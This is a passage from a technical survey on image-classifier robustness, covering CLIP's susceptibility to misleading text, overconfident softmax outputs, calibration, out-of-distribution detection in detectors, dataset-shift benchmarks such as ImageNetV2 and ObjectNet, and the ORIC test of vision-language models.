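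Early defences against misleading words required extra training. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three. One learns a transformation of CLIP's output. PAINT retrains CLIP on artificial examples of misleading text, then blends the new weights with the old. Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned token before the class name in each caption.

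Newer methods try to switch off the parts of CLIP that respond to text. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates these parts and suppresses them while the model runs, without retraining it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also intervenes while the model runs, but first trains a separate network on ImageNet photographs without using their labels.

Suppressing text could make a classifier worse when words are the best evidence available, as when two medicine bottles differ only in their labels. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would show little of this problem, because few of the classes require reading. A fuller test would include pictures in which the text is correct and necessary.

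Another weakness is that two of the test sets in the 2026 study contain only 171 and 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. An accuracy of 70% on 110 photographs has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small differences between defences could be due to chance. The researchers also used an image-editing model to add seven other kinds of text, including neon signs, billboards and watermarks, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. This set is much larger and more varied, but the editing may also change other parts of the images.

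### Misleading text and newer models

The problem extends beyond the first CLIP models. *Not What You Asked For* cites SCAM, the largest collection of real photographs with misleading text at the time. On SCAM, the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26%. Researchers often count CLIP itself as a vision-language model, so this average doesn't measure how well models that answer in text resist misleading words. It also doesn't show how the strongest systems of 2026 perform.

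*Not What You Asked For* also describes SceneTAP, which provides more direct evidence. SceneTAP uses a language model to plan text that suits the scene and to place it where it is most likely to mislead. This text fooled leading vision-language models of the time, even when the researchers put it into physical scenes. Planned text is a harder test than a random word on a sticky note, so these results don't show how often text typically misleads the models.

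## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

A wrong label does less harm when the network's confidence is low, because a program can then refer the picture to a person. But the network that labelled a banana "toaster" was 99% confident, and some of the networks that misidentified the tilted school bus were very confident too.

### What softmax confidence measures

The softmax has to divide 100% among the classes on its list, and the result depends only on the differences between the logits. The cow photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 got 84% confidence. A vague shape with logits of 1, −1 and −2 would also be classified as "cow" with 84% confidence, although the evidence for every class is weaker. A picture can therefore get high confidence without resembling the training photographs, as long as one class scores well above the others.

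With more classes, the top logit needs a larger lead over the others to give the same confidence. If all the other logits are equal, 90% confidence requires a lead of 2.9 with three classes and 9.1 with 1,000. Training produces such leads because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 100%. Ordinary training sets contain no pictures labelled "none of these", so the loss never penalises a large lead on a picture that fits none of the classes.

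### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many networks' confidence gets arbitrarily close to 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged), convolutions, pooling and other standard layers. It doesn't cover Vision Transformers, because self-attention is not piecewise linear.

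The proof takes an input $x$, multiplies all its values by a number $\alpha$, and lets $\alpha$ grow:

1. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and non-zero output, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. It must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
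3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k+b_k$, where $s_k$ and $b_k$ are constants. The class with the largest $s_k$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability approaches 100%.

The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest $s_k$. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

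Suppose there are two classes, with logits of $2a$ and $a$. The confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2a}}{e^{2a}+e^{a}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and scaling an input by $a$ gives them logits of $2a$ and $a$. The softmax confidence in the first class is 73% at $a=1$ and 99.3% at $a=5$. Confidence rises because the gap between the logits grows from 1 to 5, even though their ratio is unchanged and scaling up the input adds no new evidence. Dividing both logits by 2 before the softmax would only delay the problem, since confidence would still reach 99.3% at $a=10$.

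Some classifiers become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. A radial basis function network computes its logits from similarities to training examples, and these similarities fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each class gets about the same probability.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the theorem. Pixel values are bounded, so nobody can move along such a line indefinitely and still have an image. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers typically had to multiply random noise by 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence, which pushes most of the values past the maximum brightness. When they forced the values back into the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images, which were valid but still noise. A picture of an elephant in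 a living room has ordinary pixel values, so the theorem alone doesn't explain errors on pictures like that.

Another of their experiments suggests that noise and natural photographs pose different problems. They trained a second network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it received noise. The table shows average confidence:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
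|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the classes in training) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The extra training reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, but did not change confidence on photographs of other classes. These photographs probably share many edges, textures and parts with the training images, so they activate the features that the network uses to distinguish its own classes.

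### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the pictures that it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting pictures into bins according to their confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here $|B_s|$ is the number of pictures in bin $s$, $N$ is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 60 pictures with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, and labels another 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

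A useless classifier can have a low ECE. If ten classes are equally common, a program that answers "cow" to everything with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero. Rare failures can also have little effect on ECE because it is an average. If 10 pictures in 1,000 contain a misplaced elephant and the classifier gets all 10 wrong with 95% confidence, they add less than one percentage point to the ECE.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes when photographs are damaged. They tested ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on 16 kinds of damage at five levels, and compared several ways of improving the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant chosen on undamaged pictures. With a constant of 2, the cow photograph's confidence would fall from 84% to 63%, and its label would stay the same. An ensemble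 averages the probabilities from several networks, in this case ten, that started from different random weights. The table shows ECE in percentage points across the 80 versions of the test set:

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method's calibration got worse as image damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged pictures, but the constant that suits them is too small once accuracy drops. The ensemble did much better. On CIFAR-10, doubling the filters in a single network brought no such benefit, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seed can behave differently on unusual images. Averaging their answers lowers the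 confidence wherever they disagree. But later evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), a study of 420 models, cites work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

### Calibration of newer models

Newer models tend to be underconfident on ordinary pictures, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), and a shift in the data leaves them well calibrated or slightly overconfident. Older models become much more overconfident under the same shifts. Part of the newer models' advantage may arise because their initial underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that the shift adds. A model that is 90% accurate but only 80% confident can lose 10 points of accuracy before it becomes overconfident, even if its confidence doesn't respond to the shift.

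CLIP's confidence depends heavily on a scaling factor. Suppose an image's similarity is 0.30 to one caption and 0.25 to another. Applying the softmax to these raw values gives probabilities of 51% and 49%, but if CLIP first multiplies them by 100, the first caption gets 99.3%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities from raw similarities as nearly uniform and therefore underconfident.

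Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. The calibration of CLIP models depended on the source and amount of training data, and those trained on one set of 80 million captioned images were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. But after temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including on shifted images.

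That success may not carry over to other kinds of image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines large pretrained models for satellite pictures. For one of them, temperature scaling on clear images barely changed the ECE under cloud, which went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. Ensembles helped only partly.

### Unknown objects with known labels

All of these calibration tests use pictures whose correct label is one of the classes the model was trained on. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) studied what detectors do with objects outside their training classes. They used detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. Their opening examples contain elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which is a VOC class. In these images, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77.

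Detectors seem better equipped for this problem than classifiers, because they learn to reject regions without any object of interest. Dhamija and colleagues explain why the usual designs can still fail:

- Faster R-CNN has an extra "background" class, but its training examples can include only a few of the endless things that are not on the list. In practice, the detector also reports a class whenever that class's own score is high enough, even if "background" scores higher.
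- RetinaNet gives each class an independent score, so it could give all of them a low one. Nothing guarantees that it will do so for an unfamiliar object.
- Detectors in the YOLO family first estimate whether a region contains one of the known objects, but this estimate is also high for many unknown ones.

The softmax does not fully explain these errors, because RetinaNet, whose class scores don't have to add up to 100%, can also mistake an unknown object for a cow. Features that are good enough to separate cows from the other 19 classes may also respond strongly to an elephant, which has four legs and a large body.

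### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

OOD detection adds a separate check that scores each input and rejects it if the score is too low. The simplest score is the confidence itself, the maximum softmax probability. A common alternative is the energy score, $\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which also depends on how high the logits are overall. The photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the vague shape with logits of 1, −1 and −2 both have a confidence of 84%, but the photograph's energy score is 4.2 and the shape's is only 1.2.

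Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known objects accepted against the share of unknown objects accepted, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three known objects score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The known object scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

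Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared many scores on the same Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained on VOC and one on driving scenes. The unknown objects in these results come from COCO. "Accepted" is the share of detections on the COCO images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones:

| Score | VOC: AUROC | VOC: accepted | Driving: AUROC | Driving: accepted |
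|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7% | 60.3% | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 44.2% | 95.1% | 24.4% |

An AUROC of 83% sounds respectable, but at this threshold, the softmax score lets through 72% of the detections it should reject.

PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method. It averages the detector's features inside a box and measures how far they are from the average features of the nearest known class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. It then ranks this distance among those of known objects whose boxes have a similar size and the same contact with the edge of the picture. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a score of 0.96. PLUM gave it a rank of 0.002, so almost no comparable known object was as unusual. (A zebra that looked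 like a horse passed the test.)

The method takes its features from the last stage before the layers built specifically for the known classes. With VOC, its average AUROC was 93.0% using these features, but only 65.0% using features from just before the final scores. This gap helps explain the detector's confidence. The later layers can tell a horse from 19 other classes without preserving what distinguishes a horse from a giraffe, so the final scores may contain little information about that difference.

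Some of PLUM's success comes from the scene rather than the object. Lee and colleagues also scored boxes in areas where the detector had found nothing. A score based only on objects should have an AUROC of about 50% on these boxes. PLUM was within 6 points of that in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, where the unknown objects came from a collection called OpenImages, it reached 73.5%, so it was partly detecting which collection a picture came from.

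### Objects that get no score

An object can only be scored if the detector has put a box around it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) therefore counted what happened to every labelled unknown object. They first corrected the standard benchmark. Its supposedly unknown images included 106 with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, both of which are VOC classes. Lee and colleagues used the uncorrected version, so some detections they counted as errors may be correct.

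Montoya and colleagues also separated images with objects similar to the VOC classes, such as zebras and bears, from images with less similar ones. These are the results for Faster R-CNN on COCO images. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it is approximate:

| Objects and score | Given a known label | Flagged as unknown | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, softmax | 33.5% | 10.2% | 56% |
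| Similar, energy | 16.0% | 24.8% | 59% |
| Less similar, softmax | 15.2% | 5.2% | 80% |
| Less similar, energy | 9.8% | 9.9% | 80% |

The detector was more likely to miss an unknown object than to mislabel it. Confident mislabelling happened mainly with objects that resembled a known class. On objects less similar to the known classes, the energy score flagged only about a tenth, yet its AUROC was 82.3% because AUROC excludes the objects the detector missed.

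Detectors learn to ignore unknown objects. This is harmless if the object is a spoon on a table, but on a road, ignoring an object could be as dangerous as mislabeling it. With a lower detection threshold, the score could be used to check more objects, but the detector would also produce more false boxes.

No score was best for every detector. With YOLOv8 and the similar COCO objects, the energy score had an AUROC of only 57.0%, compared with 85.2% for the maximum softmax probability. A score that works well on one detector may need testing again on another.

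### Known objects in the wrong place

Even a perfect detector of unknown classes would help little with the elephant in the living room, because every object in the picture belonged to a known class. A score that assesses one box at a time doesn't measure how strange a combination of objects is. It might flag a chair labelled "couch" if the elephant had made the features inside the chair's box unusual, but it can't flag a cup that no longer has a box to score.

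A score for the whole image can also miss a small unfamiliar object. If an elephant covers 5 of 100 patches in a picture of a living room and the other patches' features stay the same, the average features move only 5% of the way from those of the living room to those of an elephant, so the score may stay close to its value for an ordinary living room. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) considers object-level detection harder but better suited to real systems, since a picture can contain both known and unknown objects.

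The benchmarks can't show how well these scores would handle the elephant, because their unfamiliar images exclude known classes by design. A suitable test would paste known objects into likely and unlikely scenes, then check whether the score falls more in the unlikely ones when the detector makes a mistake. A score that fell for every unlikely scene would also wrongly flag objects the detector had labelled correctly.

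## Whether larger and more varied training data helps

If a detector misses an elephant in a living room because its training photographs never showed one indoors, adding such photographs should help, but nobody can list every odd scene in advance. It therefore matters whether a much larger and more varied training set also improves accuracy on unusual images nobody planned for. To test this, researchers need unedited photographs that differ from the training images in ordinary ways.

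### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to collect a test set identical in kind to ImageNet's. To make ImageNetV2, they repeated the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period, gave online workers the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Models trained on ImageNet were still less accurate on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best network in the study from 82.9% to 72.2%.

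One possible reason was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the same validation images. The newest networks had the most opportunity for this, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The choice of photographs mattered more. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class, then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures:

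| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average share of workers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original validation images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest share in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a bias in the matching. The share of workers who picked each photograph was only a rough estimate, because it came from a small group. A photograph that 60% of all workers would pick can reach 80% by luck in a group of ten. If the new candidates included more such borderline pictures than ImageNet did, the matched set would be harder than it seemed. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points remained unexplained.

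Most of the drop therefore probably comes from harder pictures, though they seem to be harder only for networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

### Objects photographed at home

ObjectNet was designed to differ from ImageNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. Following instructions on a phone, participants placed each object in one of four rooms, turned it as directed, and photographed it from one of three angles. The researchers chose the room, position and angle at random, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. They kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

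On these 113 classes, ImageNet-trained networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. Seven people identified which objects were present in the scenes with about 95% accuracy.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the conditions they varied. For a ResNet-152 with an overall accuracy of 29%, they found gaps between the best and worst conditions of 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But these figures are weak evidence, because they ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. A class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. Even if the room made no difference, chance would typically put the best and worst of four rooms more than 10 points apart.

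Clutter is another possible cause. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave networks only what was inside them. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran the same networks on whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping removes other objects but also enlarges the one that remains, so removing clutter may not explain the whole gain.

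A large gap remains. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, Borji (2020) generously assumed that cropping would add 30 points to the best published results, which still left them at least 15 points below ImageNet accuracy. Some of that gap must come from the test itself, since Borji found a few wrong labels and a number of objects that people could hardly recognise.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On other datasets, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. A small amount of the right kind of data therefore didn't solve the problem. However, the earlier layers, which compute the features, weren't retrained, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the whole network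 trained on varied photographs from the start.

### Accuracy on the line

Networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this relationship with more than 3,000 models and several pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. In many of the pairs, a model's accuracy on the ordinary set almost completely determined its accuracy on the shifted one. Miller and colleagues rescaled the accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A straight line then explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 ImageNet models.

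Recht and colleagues describe a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

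Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to this gives a linear function of $s$, so the rescaled accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 for both sets, and the mean difficulty is 0 for the old set and 0.5 for the new one. A model with skill 1 scores 76.0% on the old set and 63.8% on the new one. A model with skill 1.5 scores 85.6% and 76.0%, so the better model loses less accuracy, as on ImageNetV2.

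Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation. The illustration assumes that the same pictures are difficult for every model. If a model used different cues, different pictures would be difficult for it, and its accuracy could lie off the line.

More training data of the same kind improved accuracy on shifted data only as much as ordinary accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images. On a plot of accuracy on shifted data against ordinary accuracy, these networks fell on the same line as those trained on the full set.

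Some shifts produce no such line. In one task, models had to recognise tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on these samples. This looks like another case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better on shifted images anyway, higher shifted accuracy doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line, and call this distance effective robustness:

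$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' fit on the original percentage scale is $\beta=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_1-20.2$. Suppose a model scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%, so its effective robustness is 70 − 64.2 = 5.8 points.

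A second model that scores 83% and 72% has an effective robustness of only 0.1 points, because the line predicts 71.9%. It is still more accurate than the first on both sets, so most users should prefer it. Effective robustness is more useful for testing whether a change in training did more than raise accuracy in general.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that larger and more varied training data was the main thing that raised models above the line on unedited photographs, though the gains were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Two networks trained on the same 300 million pictures from Google had 1.1 and −0.2 points, so even a training set that large did not guarantee a gain.

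### Why CLIP leaves the line

OpenAI's CLIP models lie much further above the line. They lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the loss that matches images with captions, and the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify.

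To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images and this text using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both stayed close to the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captioned images, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

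They then tried to get CLIP's robustness almost without captions. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A network first trained on the images alone by learning to match altered copies of the same photograph. Then it learned to classify the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. Its results were close to those of a CLIP model that used all the captions:

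| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Neither changing the prompts nor training on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's explained CLIP's advantage. The earlier experiments with random subsets had already shown that changing the number of images moves models along the line. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the source of its training images, and they credit the greater diversity of those images.

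This is strong evidence that captions are not the direct cause, although they allow training on pictures nobody has labelled by hand. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Fang and colleagues compared whole collections, which differ in many ways, and their networks were much less accurate than OpenAI's. Other researchers found that training on a mixture of two sources produced a level of effective robustness between those of the two sources alone. If variety by itself were the cause, the mixture should have done better than either. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

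Part of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. An ImageNet-trained network does better on ImageNet's test because it has learned that collection's peculiarities. It loses some of this advantage on any other test set, while CLIP has less of it to lose. Miller and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used ImageNet-trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training. On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, these networks lost less accuracy than networks trained on the original.

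This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP also beats ImageNet-trained networks outright on some shifted sets, including sketches.

### Near-copies of the test images

CLIP might do well on sketches because it has trained on very similar ones. Researchers designed ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, to be unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, but drawings are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for near-duplicates of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. By contrast, 2.67% of ImageNet's validation photographs had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training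 set, and 0.14% had them in LAION-400M.

The researchers measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, but 69% of those with an almost identical training image. The similar images may not have caused the higher accuracy, since clear, conventional drawings may be both more common on the web and easier to recognise.

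Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images and trained CLIP again. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note its similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

If the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, for example, the procedure deletes every LAION image whose similarity to it is above 0.6. The new model has no closer match for any test sketch than an ImageNet-trained network has. When the procedure was repeated for other test sets, accuracy fell on some of them but remained high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

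The experiment removed only training images that were too close to a test sketch, so thousands of other dog drawings could remain. ImageNet contains few drawings because its workers were instructed to avoid them. The pruned collection therefore matched ImageNet in how close its nearest image was to the test sketches, but not in how many drawings it contained. Removing all the drawings would be a stricter test.

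### Tests for models trained on the web

A test meant to be unfamiliar to ImageNet-trained networks may thus be fairly ordinary for a model trained on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduces a benchmark meant to be out-of-distribution for web-trained models, along with a laboratory study of people. Its images are now public too, so later training sets may include them. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem and put a red border, one pixel wide, around every ObjectNet picture. Testers must remove the border before running a model on the pictures, and anyone can search a training set for pictures that still have it.

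In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make strange pictures of ten kinds of animal from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". OpenAI's CLIP models classified 38% of these pictures correctly. But a search program had refined the prompts over eight rounds to cause as many errors as possible, so the 38% figure doesn't show how often CLIP fails on unusual photographs.

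The audit covered 22 models, including some that answer questions about pictures. It also used photographs with misleading words and ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. People recognise about 90% of them. SigLIP2, a newer family of models similar to CLIP, did best on almost all of the classification tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-chosen training data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also uses a different loss, and they didn't separate the two effects. In question answering, every family of models was less accurate on the unusual pictures, but the drop was smaller for models with a SigLIP image network. None of the 22 models is among the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

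### Better rules or familiar pictures

CLIP's success has two possible explanations. Varied training images may break the link between a label and its usual surroundings, so that the network relies more on the object. Or the web may contain so many kinds of picture that few test images are unfamiliar. In that case, the network could still be using the same shortcuts and would fail on rarer images.

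ObjectNet gives some support to the first explanation. CLIP does better on it than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, and copies on the web are an unlikely cause because people took these photographs specially for the test. But the web has many casual photographs of household objects, and some show odd angles and messy rooms.

Results for particular kinds of variation fit the second explanation better. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models, besides being weak on unusual poses, were no more robust than other models to unusual backgrounds. They also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds in CounterAnimal. If large-scale training taught a general rule for recognising objects, its advantage should extend to backgrounds and poses. Tu and colleagues also found that the source of the training images affected which variations a model handled well. Models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes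 better, while those trained on OpenAI's collection handled unusual backgrounds and poses better. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend.

For camera-trap and satellite images, the effect of extra training data also depends on what the data contain. Miller and colleagues found that training on ImageNet first changed the relationship between accuracy at familiar and new camera-trap locations. For satellite images, it changed the models' accuracy but not the relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

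I think the most likely account combines the two explanations. A network learns to ignore whatever varies independently of the label in its training images, which helps with new images that vary in the same ways but much less with kinds of variation the training images lack. If so, adding data helps most when whoever collects it knows which variation is missing.

For a direct test, researchers could delete every picture of an elephant indoors from CLIP's training set, keep elephants outdoors and other animals indoors, and retrain the model. If the new model recognised elephants in living rooms as well as the original did, it would have learned a rule that extends to new combinations. Retraining would be feasible, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained a small CLIP model in several days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Finding every indoor elephant in hundreds of millions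 of pictures would be harder, because captions often leave out the setting.

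## Vision-language models and objects out of place

Developers of most vision-language models keep their training pictures secret, so outsiders can't delete the pictures of indoor elephants and retrain. They can still show a finished model ordinary photographs and ask which objects are present. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 COCO photographs and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a train in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present but unlikely in their surroundings. The other half are about absent objects that the surroundings make likely, such as a ball on a baseball field.

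### Choosing unlikely and missing objects

The researchers chose the present objects in three steps:

1. Rank the kinds of object in a photograph by the area they cover, and split the list at the median.
2. Give GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, but not the photograph, and ask whether each smaller object is there too.
3. Keep the objects for which GPT-5 answers "no", and pick from them at random.

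Given a desk, a chair and a monitor, GPT-5 would probably answer "yes" for a computer mouse and "no" for a train, so the train would go into the test.

To choose absent objects to ask about, they used CLIP to find the other photograph most similar to the original. They then scored the name of every object absent from the original against this second photograph and kept the highest-scoring names. A photograph of a kitchen without an oven might lead to a question about an oven.

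Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found problems with six. Of the remaining 294, they judged the conflict between scene and answer to be strong in 169 and borderline in 125.

### Scores on ORIC

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "yes", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of present objects that it finds:

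$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 74.6% for "yes" answers, which gives an F1 of 78.5. Its F1 for "no" was 80.6, and the average of the two, called macro F1, was 79.55. When half of the correct answers are "yes", macro F1 can't exceed accuracy, and it falls well below accuracy if a model strongly favours one answer. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to everything, so it was right half the time but had a macro F1 of 33.3.

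| Model | Present objects found | Absent objects denied | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% | 79.55 |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 86.6% | 78.61 |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.6% | 82.4% | 76.87 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 81.5% | 67.6% | 74.37 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (a detector) | 91.7% | 55.1% | 72.48 |

(The paper prints 88.6% for the absent objects that GPT-5 denied, but its overall figures for GPT-5 imply 86.6%.)

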